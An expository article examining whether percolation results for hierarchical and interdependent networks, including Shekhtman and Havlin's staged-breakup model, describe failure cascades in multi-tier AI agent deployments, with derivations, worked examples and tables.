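# Do percolation results for hierarchical networks describe how failures spread through multi-tier AI agent deployments?

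## The question and the ideas it needs

Percolation theory, a branch of statistical physics, studies how a network stays connected when some of its parts are missing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Percolation on complex networks*, trace it to work on the formation of gels in the 1940s. Researchers now use it to study epidemics, road traffic and the robustness of infrastructure. One of its newer results is about networks made of groups within groups. *Percolation of Hierarchical Networks and Networks of Networks* (Shekhtman and Havlin, 2018) showed that such a network can break apart in stages, with its largest connected piece shrinking abruptly along the way. Shekhtman and Havlin had infrastructure in mind. Companies have since begun to run large, multi-tier deployments of AI agents, which are language models that software runs in a loop so they can plan, use tools and react to the results.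 The question is whether the same result describes how failures spread through these deployments.

Suppose a software company runs 55 agents on one product. Forty-eight workers write and test code in six groups of eight. Each group has a supervisor agent that hands out tasks, and an orchestrator agent above the six supervisors divides up the whole job. All 55 agents use the same code repository and database, and they send every request to a single model service, which another company operates.

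Such *agent fleets* exist, mostly in software development. Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, ran a larger one for a week to build a web browser. A root planner split the job among subplanners, which could create their own subplanners, and workers at the bottom wrote the code (Lin, *Towards self-driving codebases*). Most runs peaked at several hundred agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, found from talks with industry that few organisations were deliberately connecting their agents as of mid-2026.

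Each agent, tool, data store and service is a *node*, and a *link* is any channel through which one node affects another. Reid and colleagues count structured calls between programs, plain-language messages, and files that two agents both read and write as links. A *dependency link* is stronger, because one node stops working when the other does. Every agent in the example has a dependency link to the model service. The dependency runs one way, since the service keeps running when a worker crashes.

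A *module* is a group of nodes that are more densely linked to one another than to the rest of the network, and a *bridging node* has at least one link that leaves its module. If the eight workers in a group review one another's code, they and their supervisor form a module. The supervisor is a bridging node because it also exchanges messages with the orchestrator. A *tier* is a level of the deployment, though people use the word "tier" for several different things.

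### Percolation in a random graph

The simplest percolation problem starts from a random graph, in which each pair of n nodes is linked with the same small probability. The average number of links per node is the mean degree, c. A *component* is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links, and a *giant component* is one that holds a fixed fraction of all nodes however large the network is.

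Brooks (2023), in *A tutorial on networks in social systems*, derives the size of the giant component in a few steps. Let u be the chance that a given node lies outside it. For that to happen, each of the other n − 1 nodes must either have no link to the given node, or have a link to it and lie outside the giant component as well. The probability of a link is c/(n − 1), so each of the other nodes meets this condition with probability 1 − (1 − u)c/(n − 1). All of them meet it with that number raised to the power n − 1, which for large n comes to u = e^(−c(1−u)). Writing S = 1 − u for the share of nodes inside the giant component gives

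S = 1 − e^(−cS).

S = 0 always solves this equation. A positive solution exists only when the right-hand side is steeper than the left at S = 0. The right-hand side has slope c there and the left has slope 1, so there is no giant component when c is at or below 1. Above 1, the giant component grows quickly with c. S is about 0.58 at c = 1.5, 0.80 at c = 2 and 0.94 at c = 3.

We model failures by deleting nodes at random until a *surviving fraction* p remains. The survivors still form a random graph, with mean degree cp. If c = 4 and half the nodes are deleted, the survivors have a mean degree of 2, and 80 percent of them are in the giant component. In the theory, only these nodes count as working, and their share of the original nodes, here 40 percent, is the *functional cluster*, P. With 70 percent of the nodes deleted, P is about 9 percent. At 75 percent, the mean degree reaches 1 and the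 giant component disappears. The surviving fraction at which this happens, p = 1/c, is the *percolation threshold*. P falls continuously to zero at this threshold, so the abrupt drops in Shekhtman and Havlin's networks must come from something that a random graph under random failures lacks.

### Three meanings of "tier"

Network scientists distinguish several kinds of hierarchy. *Hierarchy measure for complex networks* (Mones, Vicsek and Vicsek, 2012) separates nested hierarchies, in which larger units contain smaller ones, from flow hierarchies, in which influence runs from higher nodes to lower ones. An army is both, and *Interplay Between Hierarchy and Centrality in Complex Networks* (2021) lists an army made up of soldiers as a nested hierarchy and military command as a flow hierarchy.

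The example fleet is tiered in each of these ways. Its workers form groups and the groups form the fleet, a structure *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021) describes as "teams and teams of teams". The fleet also has a chain of command from the orchestrator through the supervisors to the workers. Writers on agent software usually mean the chain of command when they call a design hierarchical. For example, *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) describes top-level managers that coordinate mid-level managers, which oversee teams of specialised workers.

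Engineers have a further meaning, the service stack, in which agents run on a model, the model runs on system software, and the software runs on hardware and electric power. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, work with a stack of eleven such layers and expect failures to travel upward through it more often than downward, because upper layers need the lower ones. (Reid and colleagues use "tier" for something else again, the degree of common governance between interacting agents.)

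The hierarchical percolation result concerns only nested groups. Shekhtman and Havlin illustrate it with geography, where links are dense within neighbourhoods, fewer across a city, and fewer still between cities. In their single-network model, no node directs the others, and no node supports all the others the way the model service supports all the agents.

This excludes more than it may seem to, because a chart of nested groups and a chart of command can look identical. According to Lin, Cursor's workers each have their own copy of the code and do not communicate with other workers, so a subplanner and its workers form a hub with spokes. Removing the subplanner leaves its workers disconnected from one another, whereas a true module would keep most of its internal links. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the hierarchical pattern "a tree of subgraphs", which does not specify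 whether the subgraphs have any density of internal links.

Mones and colleagues show how to turn a nested hierarchy into a flow hierarchy by adding one virtual node for each group and drawing arrows from each group to the groups it contains. But the virtual nodes only keep track of the grouping, and the procedure gives no way to turn a chain of command into modules.

### Four ways a fleet can fail

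A failure can spread through a fleet when agents lose something they need. When a supervisor crashes, its eight workers finish their current tasks and then sit idle. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns agent builders that teams using direct synchronous calls, in which one agent waits for another's answer, tend to discover this dependence only when one agent's delay or failure takes down the whole workflow. Models that remove nodes and trace the effects along dependency links fit this kind of failure. One much-studied example is the cascade between two networks whose nodes depend on each other.

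In *contagion*, a fault can spread without any node stopping. For example, a worker writes a false statement about the database into a shared file, a second worker builds on it, and both keep running. A malicious instruction can spread the same way. The model that fits this case keeps all the nodes but keeps each link only with probability q, the *transmission probability*. The outbreak is the component that contains the first faulty node. On a random graph, the formula for S then holds with cq in place of c, so in a fleet with a mean degree of 4 and a q of one half, an outbreak could reach 80 percent of the agents. Li and colleagues caution that q in this mapping is the total chance of transmission between two nodes over the whole episode, which for agents would mean many messages rather than one.

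The same equation therefore describes both cases, but a large giant component is good for an operator worried about lost nodes and bad for one worried about contagion. Extra links between groups help with lost nodes but make contagion worse.

In an *overload cascade*, the work of failed nodes moves to other nodes and exceeds their capacity. If two of the six supervisors fail and the orchestrator passes their work to the remaining four, each of those has 50% more work, and some of them may fail in turn. Models of load redistribution fit this case. *Spatio-temporal propagation of cascading overload failures* (2015) emphasises that such cascades are nonlocal, meaning that an overload, unlike an infection, can spread to nodes that are not neighbours of the last one to fail.

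*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, raises the possibility of translating overload models into simpler dependency models, since a node that fails under load shifted from another node in effect depended on that node. The translation draws on overloads that spread at a nearly constant speed, which may or may not happen in agent fleets. Congestion can also severely slow a fleet in which nothing has failed. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that when Cursor had twenty agents coordinate through one file with a lock on it, they slowed to the throughput of two or three.

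If the model service goes down, all 55 agents stop together, and no failure has spread from one agent to another. This is a *common-cause failure*. *Modelling interdependencies between the electricity and information infrastructures* (2008) distinguishes common-cause failures from cascading ones, while noting that the former can set off the latter. The agents' dependency links to the service matter, but they are all one step long, and the pattern of links among the agents does not affect the result. An ordinary reliability calculation fits this case, based on how often the service fails and how many agents rely on it.

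Common causes can also be less visible than an outage. Agents that run on the same model are likely to share its blind spots, and even different models have some blind spots in common. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. An operator who finds twenty agents making the same mistake cannot tell from the number alone whether the mistake spread between them or each agent made it independently.

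### Conditions for carrying the result over

Searches of the preprint literature in late 2026 found no study that applies the staged-breakup result for hierarchical networks to agent fleets. The nearest work studies contagion with other methods. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) applies the ordinary random-graph formula to a fleet and proposes *segmentation*, dividing the fleet into parts that cannot pass faults to one another, to cap outbreaks. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) adapts an epidemic model to false claims that language-model agents pass on or correct. Applying the staged-breakup result to agents is, for now, an inference by analogy. The analogy holds only if the fleet matches the theory in its structure, in the rule by which nodes fail and in the order of failures, and if the theory's measure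 of damage matters to the operator.

Even the simple formula can badly mispredict a network's structure. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) maps the trust links among 626 agents on the Pilot Protocol, whose mean degree is about 5. A random graph of that size and mean degree would have more than 99 percent of its nodes in the giant component and about four nodes with no links. In the actual network, the giant component holds 65.8 percent of the agents, and 66 agents have no link to any other.

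The sharpness of the transition also depends on network size. Shekhtman and Havlin checked their theory on simulated networks of a million nodes. At the threshold, the largest component of a random graph has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes, which is 1 percent of a million-node network but about 15 percent of a fleet of 300. A transition that is sharp in the theory would probably look blurred in a fleet of that size.

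In percolation, a surviving node counts as working if it belongs to the largest cluster. Agents respond to their neighbours in more complicated ways. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) had language-model agents decide whether to share a post, given how many of their contacts had shared it. At the same fraction of sharing contacts, the response changed with the number of contacts and with the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts did not match the actual cascades, and the errors were larger on networks where some agents had far more contacts than others. A fairly simple theory predicted the cascades, including their tipping points, once it used responses measured in context. This is encouraging for modelling in general, but modellers have to measure the response rule for each kind of agent and task before trusting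 a threshold.

The hierarchical result rests on a strong assumption about the order of failures. Shekhtman and Havlin remove nodes with top-level links first, then those with links at the next level down. They argue that long-distance links are more likely to fail or be attacked, and that nodes connecting communities carry extra load. In the example fleet, the orchestrator and supervisors would fail before any worker. A capable attacker might choose that order, but ordinary crashes, if they strike at random, would mostly hit workers, which make up 48 of the 55 agents. The order can make a large difference. Li and colleagues note that networks with a few very highly connected hubs withstand random failures well but are extremely fragile when an attacker targets the hubs.

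Percolation theory measures damage by the size of the largest cluster, while an operator wants finished and correct work. Cursor's workers are cut off from one another by design and still produce code. Agents can also stay connected while their work goes wrong. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics* describes an older version of the Cursor fleet trying to rebuild the database program SQLite. One run made 68,000 changes to the code in about two hours and accumulated more than 70,000 conflicts between those changes before the team paused it. A single file, which 1,173 different agents had touched, accounted for 7,771 of the conflicts. Those agents could all still reach one another through the shared code, so a measure based on the largest cluster would have shown no damage.

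## Theory of cascades between interdependent networks

A single random graph loses its giant component gradually as its nodes fail, but two random graphs that depend on each other can lose theirs all at once. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, which *Nature* published in 2010, and much of the later theory builds on their model. Their motivating example was a power grid and its communication network, where the power stations need the computers for control and the computers need the stations for electricity.

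An agent fleet could contain a similar loop. Suppose each agent runs in its own container, an isolated software environment. The agents send messages to one another, while the containers exchange data along different routes. An agent stops if its container fails, and a container shuts down if its agent stops responding.

### The cascade step by step

In the model, networks A and B have the same number of nodes, and each has its own random links. Each node in A has one partner in B, and if either fails, so does the other. The cascade starts when a random fraction 1 − p of the nodes in A fail, which makes their partners in B fail. The rest of A breaks into clusters. As in the theory for one network, only the largest cluster counts as working, so the nodes in smaller clusters also fail, along with their partners. B has different links, so it breaks into different clusters, and some nodes in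 A's largest cluster now have partners outside B's largest cluster. Those nodes fail, A fragments further, and failures alternate between the networks until a stage removes no nodes.

Suppose both networks have a mean degree of 4 and 40 percent of A fails. About 88 percent of A's survivors are in its largest cluster, so 53 percent of the original nodes still work. When B breaks up, the share falls to 43 percent. It falls to 39 percent after the next stage in A and to 36 percent after the next in B. By the eighth stage the loss has slowed to about 1.4 percentage points per stage, with 30 percent of the nodes still working. The losses then grow again, and the giant component disappears at the fifteenth stage. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) shows the same plateau and sudden drop in simulations of 128,000-node networks just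 below the threshold.

All of this requires the two networks to have different links. If B's links were a copy of A's, every cluster in A would also be a cluster in B, and the cascade would end after A first broke up.

### Derivation for two random graphs

Son, Grassberger and Paczuski (2011), in *Are Percolation Transitions always Sharpened by Making Networks Interdependent?*, give a shorter derivation than the original. Let P be the share of A's original nodes that still work at the end, which is also the share in B. A node in A ends up working if it survived the initial removal, has at least one link to a working node in A, and has a partner with at least one link to a working node in B. In a random graph of mean degree k, a node has on average kP links to working nodes, and the chance that it has none is e^(−kP). The links in A and B are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

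P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^2.

For a single network, the same argument gives P = p(1 − e^(−kP)), without the square. When P is small, 1 − e^(−kP) is close to kP, so the right-hand side is about pkP for a single network and pk²P² for the coupled pair. The single-network equation therefore has a small nonzero solution when pk is slightly above 1. For the coupled pair, pk²P² is much smaller than P when P is tiny, so a very small working cluster cannot sustain itself in both networks at once, and P is either sizeable or zero.

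Substituting x = kP and rearranging the equation gives pk = x/(1 − e^(−x))^2. The right-hand side has a minimum of 2.4554 at x = 1.2564, which sets the threshold at p = 2.4554/k. Below this threshold, the only solution is P = 0, and just above it P is 1.2564/k. With k = 4, the pair collapses when p falls to about 0.61, and P drops from about 0.31 to zero.

| Surviving fraction p | P, one network alone (k = 4) | P, coupled pair (k = 4) |
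|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 0.61 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

At p = 0.62, more than a third of the nodes in the coupled pair would still be working, but losing another 1% of nodes would cause total collapse. This jump would also be less sharp in a small fleet. Buldyrev and colleagues estimate that the range of p in which some networks collapse and others survive narrows as one over the square root of the number of nodes, so with 300 agents it would probably be several percentage points wide.

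Coupling also removes the protection that hubs give a single network against random failures, because a hub in A may have a poorly connected partner in B and fail with it. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, at the same mean degree, coupled networks with a wider spread of degrees collapse after fewer initial failures. A supervisor agent with many contacts may similarly run on a container with very few connections.

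### What softens the collapse

Some nodes in real systems can work without a partner in the other network. Havlin and colleagues give the example of communication servers with emergency power supplies, which keep running when the local power station fails. In *Interdependent networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) made only some of the nodes in each network depend on the other. The collapse stayed abrupt when a large share of nodes were dependent but became continuous when the share was small, although failures still cascaded back and forth between the networks.

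Bashan, Berezin and colleagues (2012), in *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks*, give a formula for where the change happens. If a share d of the nodes in each of two equal random graphs depends on the other, the collapse is abrupt only when d is above

1 − (√(2k + 1) − 1)/k.

This critical share is 0.5 at k = 4 and about 0.64 at k = 10. Below it, the giant component disappears at p = 1/(k(1 − d)), because near the threshold almost all the dependent nodes have lost their partners and only the independent ones hold the network together. Bashan and colleagues remove nodes from both networks at the start, so their thresholds are higher than those in the table. There, a fully dependent pair with k = 4 collapses abruptly at p of about 0.78, while one with half its nodes dependent dissolves gradually at 0.5, still twice the threshold of a single network.

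A large difference in density between the networks has a similar effect. If B has far more links than A, B hardly fragments, and the pair behaves almost like A alone. Havlin and colleagues found that both the threshold and the size of the jump shrink as the difference between the two mean degrees grows. This probably applies to many software stacks, since machines in a data centre can usually reach one another by many routes.

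Nodes may also have several suppliers and need only one of them. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) applies this rule to a power grid and a communication network. In a small example, each network has three nodes and all the support links run one way, and removing one node makes the other five fail one after another. When the same links carry support in both directions, removing that node causes no further failures. *Robustness of Bidirectional Interdependent Networks* (2016) explains that a failure can pass through a node only if the node is linked to both the one that fails before it and the one that fails after it. With two-way support, both neighbours are also its suppliers, so it keeps working when one of them fails. Dependencies also run both ways in Buldyrev and colleagues' model, but each node has only one partner, and the largest-cluster rule spreads the failures further.

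### Directed links

*Breakdown of interdependent directed networks* (2016) points out that earlier robustness analyses covered only undirected networks, while most real networks are directed. Agent fleets are usually directed too, since an agent that reads another's output may have no way to send anything back.

The derivation above extends to directed networks if a node counts as working only when it can both reach its network's largest cluster and be reached from it. Suppose nodes have on average k incoming and k outgoing links, and let s be the chance that a surviving node can be reached from the cluster. By symmetry, s is also the chance that it can reach the cluster. A node can be reached through an upstream neighbour if that neighbour survived the initial removal (probability p), its partner meets both conditions in the other network (s²), and it can itself be reached (s). This gives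 s = 1 − e^(−kps³), and the fraction of nodes still working is P = ps⁴. The threshold rises to about 3.09/k. At k = 4, P drops abruptly from about 40 percent to zero when p falls to about 0.77. In a single directed network, the cluster still shrinks gradually, reaching zero at p = 1/k.

The direction of the dependencies matters even more. The example fleet depends on its model service but the service does not depend on the fleet, so failures in the fleet cannot spread back to the service. If every node in B depends on a partner in A, no node in A depends on B, and k = 4, then A breaks apart at p = 0.25, as it would alone, and B at about 0.40, both gradually. In Parshani and colleagues' solution, when all of B depends on A and the two networks are equally and sufficiently dense, the collapse becomes abrupt again once more than about 21 percent of A's nodes depend on B. Agents that deploy or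 repair the services they run on would create this kind of two-way dependence.

### The dispute over whether coupling sharpens the collapse

Buldyrev and colleagues' result is exact for large random graphs. Son and colleagues tested whether it also holds for lattices, which are grids where each node links only to its nearest neighbours. They removed links from two lattices independently and required every node to stay connected through both. The largest connected cluster shrank to zero continuously. Near the threshold p_c, its size grows as (p − p_c)^β, where a smaller β means a steeper rise and a β of zero would mean a jump. Coupling made the transition less sharp, raising β from 0.139 to 0.172 in two dimensions and from 0.417 to 0.51 in three.

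Each node in those lattices depended on its counterpart at the same position. In *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Lattice Networks*, Li, Bashan and colleagues (2012) varied the distance between partners. They also found that the collapse is continuous when partners are close together, but that it becomes abrupt beyond a distance of about 8 lattice spacings. At intermediate distances, random failures open a hole about as wide as the dependency links are long, and the edge of the hole then spreads until it destroys both networks. The system is most fragile at the distance where the behaviour changes, with a threshold of 0.738, compared with 0.683 for randomly chosen partners and 0.593 for a single lattice. In further work, Bashan and colleagues found that with random partners, any share of dependent nodes above zero makes the collapse of two lattices abrupt.

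Grassberger (2015), in *Percolation transitions in the survival of interdependent agents on multiplex networks*, revisited the question with a faster algorithm. (The "agents" in the title are nodes that need one another to survive.) He confirmed that the jump occurs in random graphs but not in two- and three-dimensional lattices, and disagreed with Li, Bashan and colleagues about the behavior at intermediate distances. Because every type of network he tried behaved differently, he advised extreme caution in applying the random-graph mathematics to real systems.

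*Percolation on interdependent one-dimensional long-range networks* (Sharabi, Bashan and colleagues, October 2026) reproduces both results in one model. The model places nodes on a line and links two nodes at distance r with probability C/r^(1+σ). A small σ gives many long links and a nearly random network, while a large σ gives mostly short links. When each node depended on its counterpart at the same position, the collapse was abrupt for σ up to 0.35 and continuous from 0.4 upward. When partners were random, it was abrupt for every σ tested. Both earlier results therefore hold for the networks studied, and whether the collapse is abrupt depends on how far the links and dependencies reach.

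A similar distinction applies to agents, although they have no positions on a grid. If a scheduler places containers on machines without regard to which agents work together, agents are paired with machines almost at random, and theory predicts an abrupt collapse. If agents that work together also share machines, failures stay clustered and the collapse should be more gradual.

In a small fleet, however, abrupt and continuous transitions may be hard to tell apart. At σ = 0.5, where the transition is continuous, the largest single jump in Sharabi and colleagues' simulations was 2 percent of the nodes in a network of about a million, but 31 percent in a network of 1,024. An operator with a few hundred agents could therefore see a sudden large loss in either case. The shift in the threshold is likely to matter more. In the same simulations, the coupled networks needed a C 1.17 to 2.4 times as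 high as a single network did to have a giant component, whether or not they collapsed abruptly.

### Two assumptions to check in software

Grassberger objects to the largest-cluster rule because it would treat a power failure that separates the north of Italy from the south as a catastrophe, though people around Milan and Naples would not mind as long as their local networks still worked. He prefers a rule based on whether a node can still get both of its essential supplies from a source. That rule suits agents better, since a worker cut off from the others can carry on while it still reaches the model service and the code repository. Membership of the largest cluster matters for tasks that need results from across the fleet, such as combining the work of all six groups into one release.

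The model also makes every dependency strict, with no fallback, retry or cache. A fallback is fairly easy to add, because an agent that can switch to a second model provider no longer depends on the first and so lowers the dependent share. (If all the agents switch at once, they may overload the second provider, which the model does not cover.) Retries and caches are harder to add because they involve time, and as Grassberger notes, the stages of the cascade take place in a fictitious time, not a real sequence of events. Failed nodes in the model also never recover. In software, a request that fails now may succeed thirty seconds later, and an agent with a cached copy of the database can keep working until the copy is out of date.

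The same dependency can therefore be harmless in a one-minute outage and strict in a three-hour one, so an operator has to measure the dependent share for a given length of outage. The operator could switch off one service at a time for that long in a test environment and count the agents that stop. Counting the services that stop when agents do is just as important, because the theory predicts no jump without that feedback.

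## Theory of staged breakup in nested networks

The abrupt drops in Shekhtman and Havlin's nested network need no dependency links. They come from the order in which its nodes fail.

### The model

The network divides into a few large modules, which divide into smaller modules, and so on for l levels. Modules at the same level all divide into the same number of smaller ones. In Shekhtman and Havlin's illustration, a network splits into 3 modules, then 12, then 36. Nodes are linked at random. A node has on average k_1 links between the largest modules, k_2 links between modules one level down, and so on to k_l links inside its smallest module, with k_i increasing from the top level to the bottom.

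Failures start with the nodes that have at least one top-level link and strike them in random order until none remain. They then strike the nodes with level-2 links, and so on downward. The chance that a node has no top-level link is e^(−k_1), so this share of the nodes remains after the first stage. Some of the lost nodes also had level-2 links, so the share remaining after the second stage is the share with no link at either level, e^(−(k_1 + k_2)). In general, the last bridging node at level i fails when the surviving fraction p reaches the cutoff

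p_i = e^(−(k_1 + … + k_i)).

Between two cutoffs, let r_j be the share of the remaining level-j bridging nodes that have survived so far. Let m_j be the number of separate parts at that stage (m_1 = 1), and write K_j for k_j + … + k_l, the mean number of links at level j and below. The share P of all original nodes in the largest cluster then solves

m_j P = p_(j−1) [(1 − r_j) e^(−k_j) (1 − e^(−K_(j+1) m_j P)) + r_j (1 − e^(−K_j m_j P))],

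with p_0 = 1. The left-hand side is the share of one part's original nodes that are in that part's largest cluster. On the right, p_(j−1) is the chance that a node survived the earlier stages. Imagine that the current stage spares each node with probability r_j. A spared node has on average K_j links within its part. A node that is not spared survives only if it has no level-j link, which has probability e^(−k_j), and it then has on average K_(j+1) links. In both cases, the last factor is the chance that at least one link leads to the largest cluster, as in the random-graph formula. (The equation is slightly approximate between cutoffs, because it gives the node at the far end of a level-j link an average chance of survival although that node is itself a target. This makes no difference at the cutoffs.)

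### A worked example

Shekhtman and Havlin use the mean degrees k = (0.05, 0.1, 6) in one plot. If the network consists of two halves, each split into two quarters, about one node in 20 has a link to the other half, and about one in ten has a link to the other quarter of its own half.

The first cutoff is e^(−0.05) = 0.951, with 4.9 percent of the nodes removed. There the largest cluster falls from 0.95 of the original nodes to 0.47. The second cutoff is e^(−0.15) = 0.861, with 13.9 percent of the nodes removed, and there the largest cluster halves again, from 0.43 to 0.21. The quarters then shrink gradually and dissolve near p = 0.17.

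The table compares this case with a pair of such networks that depend on each other and with a single network that loses its nodes in random order.

| Surviving fraction p | P, top-down removal | P, top-down removal, two dependent networks | P, random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
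| 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.22 |

Almost no nodes stop working at the two jumps. When r_j = 0, the equation becomes m_j P = p_j (1 − e^(−K_(j+1) m_j P)). The next stage begins with r_(j+1) = 1, which gives the same equation with m_(j+1) in place of m_j. The share of nodes in large clusters therefore stays the same across the jump, and P falls only because those nodes now form more clusters. Just after the second jump, 86 percent of the nodes still work, and more than 99 percent of those are still connected to the rest of their quarter.

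This differs from the collapse of two interdependent networks, where nodes outside the largest cluster stop working. An operator whose agents need only their own group would notice little at either jump.

Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin (2015), in *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks*, checked this interpretation in an earlier model with one level of modules by also measuring the second-largest cluster. That cluster jumped to the size of the largest one at the first drop, so the network had separated into equal working parts.

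For the hierarchical model, Shekhtman and Havlin simulated networks of a million nodes with six levels, in which each module splits in two, and averaged ten runs. The results closely matched the equation. A network with a mean degree of 5 at the bottom level made five abrupt jumps and then dissolved gradually near p = 0.201. A network with a mean degree of 2 at the bottom level fell apart before all the level-5 bridging nodes had been removed.

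These simulations confirm the mathematics for very large networks that meet the model's assumptions. The smallest modules had about 31,000 nodes each, whereas a fleet of 300 agents divided the same way would have nine or ten agents per module. In *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks*, Shekhtman, Havlin and other physicists caution that such models demonstrate possible mechanisms but do not precisely predict how a particular system will behave.

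### When a level splits off

A jump occurs at level i only if the modules below it still hold together once all its bridging nodes have gone. A random graph with mean degree c keeps its giant component as long as p is above 1/c, so the condition is

e^(−(k_1 + … + k_i)) ≥ 1/(k_(i+1) + … + k_l).

In the worked example, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.951 at level 1 and 0.861 at level 2, while the right-hand side is 0.164 and 0.167. The left side falls and the right side rises further down the hierarchy, so if one level fails the condition, every lower level does too. There can be at most l − 1 jumps, since nothing lies below the bottom level.

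*Physical Review E* published this version of the condition in November 2018. Shekhtman and Havlin's preprint from May of that year has only e^(−k_i) on the left side, and it describes k_i as increasing in one place and decreasing in another. The two conditions agree for the worked example but can differ when the upper levels have many links. For k = (0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.5), the preprint's condition gives three jumps, while the published one correctly gives two, because removing the bridging nodes at all three upper levels leaves only 22 percent of the nodes and the smallest modules need 40 percent to stay connected.

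Staged breakup therefore requires bridging nodes to be fairly rare. Shai, Kenett and colleagues (2014), in *Resilience of modular complex networks*, had already found this for networks with one level of modules. With a mean degree of 4, the modules separate intact only if nodes have fewer than about 1.07 links to other modules on average. Above that number, about two thirds of the nodes are bridging nodes, and removing them also destroys the modules. The whole network then breaks up continuously, before all the bridging nodes have been removed.

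Shekhtman and Havlin found the same trade-off with three levels. They kept the total mean degree at 4 and gave the second level twice as many links as the first. With up to about 0.35 top-level links per node, the network splits at both upper levels. Between 0.35 and about 1.05, it splits only at the top. Above 1.05, it breaks up in a single transition. Adding links between groups can thus remove the stages, but it also puts more nodes in the first wave of failures.

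Two extensions of the model make it somewhat more realistic. In the first, some nodes at the bottom level are hubs with very many links. Modules with these hubs are hard to break up by removing nodes at random, so nearly every level splits off in turn. A simulated four-level network of this kind went through all three possible jumps.

In the second extension, nodes that bridge at a higher level also bridge at every lower level except the bottom one. The cutoffs then become e^(−k_i), because the nodes lost at each stage include all those lost earlier. In the worked example, the second split would come after losing 9.5 percent of the nodes instead of 13.9 percent.

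Agent fleets could concentrate their links even more. In the 55-agent fleet, every message between groups goes through the orchestrator. If we ignore the shared repository and services, losing it would reduce the largest cluster from 55 agents to nine. The model's 4.9 percent figure depends on top-level links being scattered over many nodes, so it would be a poor estimate for a fleet with a single coordinator.

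### Nested networks that depend on one another

Shekhtman and Havlin also combined the two theories by letting several nested networks depend on one another. In the version where n networks form a tree of dependencies, every node has a partner in each neighbouring network, and the initial failures strike only one network. The right-hand side of the equation gains the factor (1 − e^(−K_j m_j P))^(n−1), the probability that the node's counterparts in the other n − 1 networks are all also connected.

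With two networks, the first two jumps in the worked example hardly change, as the table shows, but the last transition becomes abrupt and moves to about p = 0.41. This is the threshold for a coupled pair, 2.4554/k, applied inside each quarter. Just before the transition, about 21 percent of the nodes in each quarter still work. *Robustness of a Network of Networks* gives the general formula for a tree of n fully dependent random graphs, P = p(1 − e^(−kP))^n, which implies an abrupt collapse for any n above 1. Applied to the quarters, the formula gives a last transition near p = 0.52 for three networks and 0.64 for five.

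In the looped version, each network depends on z others, only a share d of the nodes have such dependencies, and failures strike all the networks at once. The last transition can then stay continuous. Expanding the equation for a small cluster shows that this happens when d is below k_l/(k_l + 2z), which is 0.75 in the worked example if each network depends on one other. (The published equation for this version divides only one of its two terms by m_j. Both need the division for it to match the single-network equation at d = 0.)

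In both versions, a node in one network depends only on nodes in the matching lowest-level module of another, as a power station might depend on a communication tower in its own neighbourhood. This assumption keeps failures in one part from spreading to the others after a split. When network A splits into quarters, the largest-cluster rule counts three of them as failed, along with their partners in network B. If those partners are all in the matching quarters of B, the fourth quarter loses no nodes.

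Shekhtman and Havlin do not treat dependencies that cross modules, but the same reasoning extends to them. Suppose each node in A has a partner chosen at random from all of B. After A splits into quarters, the partners of any one quarter are scattered across B, and each has on average only 6.15/4, or about 1.54, links to the others. The share x of that quarter still working must satisfy

x = 0.861 (1 − e^(−6x)) (1 − e^(−1.54x)),

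and the only solution is x = 0. The pair would survive the first split, but the second would destroy it completely, with 86 percent of A's nodes not yet removed. Placing agents' containers without regard to their groups would create dependencies of this scattered kind. Staged breakup could then turn into total collapse, provided that the dependencies are strict and run both ways.

### Why the order of removal matters

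The stages disappear if nodes in a very large network fail in random order. Shai and colleagues found that the threshold then depends only on the mean degree, however many modules the network has. *Component structure and percolation in block models* (Franchi and Newman, 2026) likewise derives that, if groups are equal in size and links have one probability inside groups and another between them, the giant component is as large as in a random graph with the same mean degree. In the worked example, the mean degree is 6.15, so the only threshold under random removal is 1/6.15, or about 0.16.

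The reason is the number of links between modules. A million-node network with k_1 = 0.05 has about 25,000 links between its halves. If 80 percent of the nodes fail at random, the largest cluster in each half keeps about 7 percent of that half's nodes, and more than 100 links still join the two clusters. The halves therefore stay joined until each one breaks up. Top-down removal cuts all 25,000 links by taking out less than 5 percent of the nodes.

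Random failures alone could split a small network into working parts, as the attack does. A fleet of 300 agents with the same mean degrees would have only seven or eight links between its halves. If half the agents fail at random, each half still has a cluster of about 47 percent of its original agents. A link joins the two clusters only if both its ends are in them. On average, 1.7 such links remain, and the chance that none remain is nearly one in five. These numbers are estimates from the model, not simulation results.

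Published simulations show the same effect in large networks of many modules with few links between them. In *Two transitions in spatial modular networks*, Gross, Vaknin and colleagues (2020) arranged modules like cities on a square grid and linked each one only to its four neighbours. Nodes averaged 4 links inside their module and 0.001 outside it, so a module of 10,000 nodes had only about ten outside links. Under random removal, their formula predicts that the modules separate from one another when p falls to about 0.59, while each module stays connected until p reaches 0.25. Both transitions were continuous. Larger modules with the same number of outside links per node had more links to their neighbours, which brought the two thresholds closer together.

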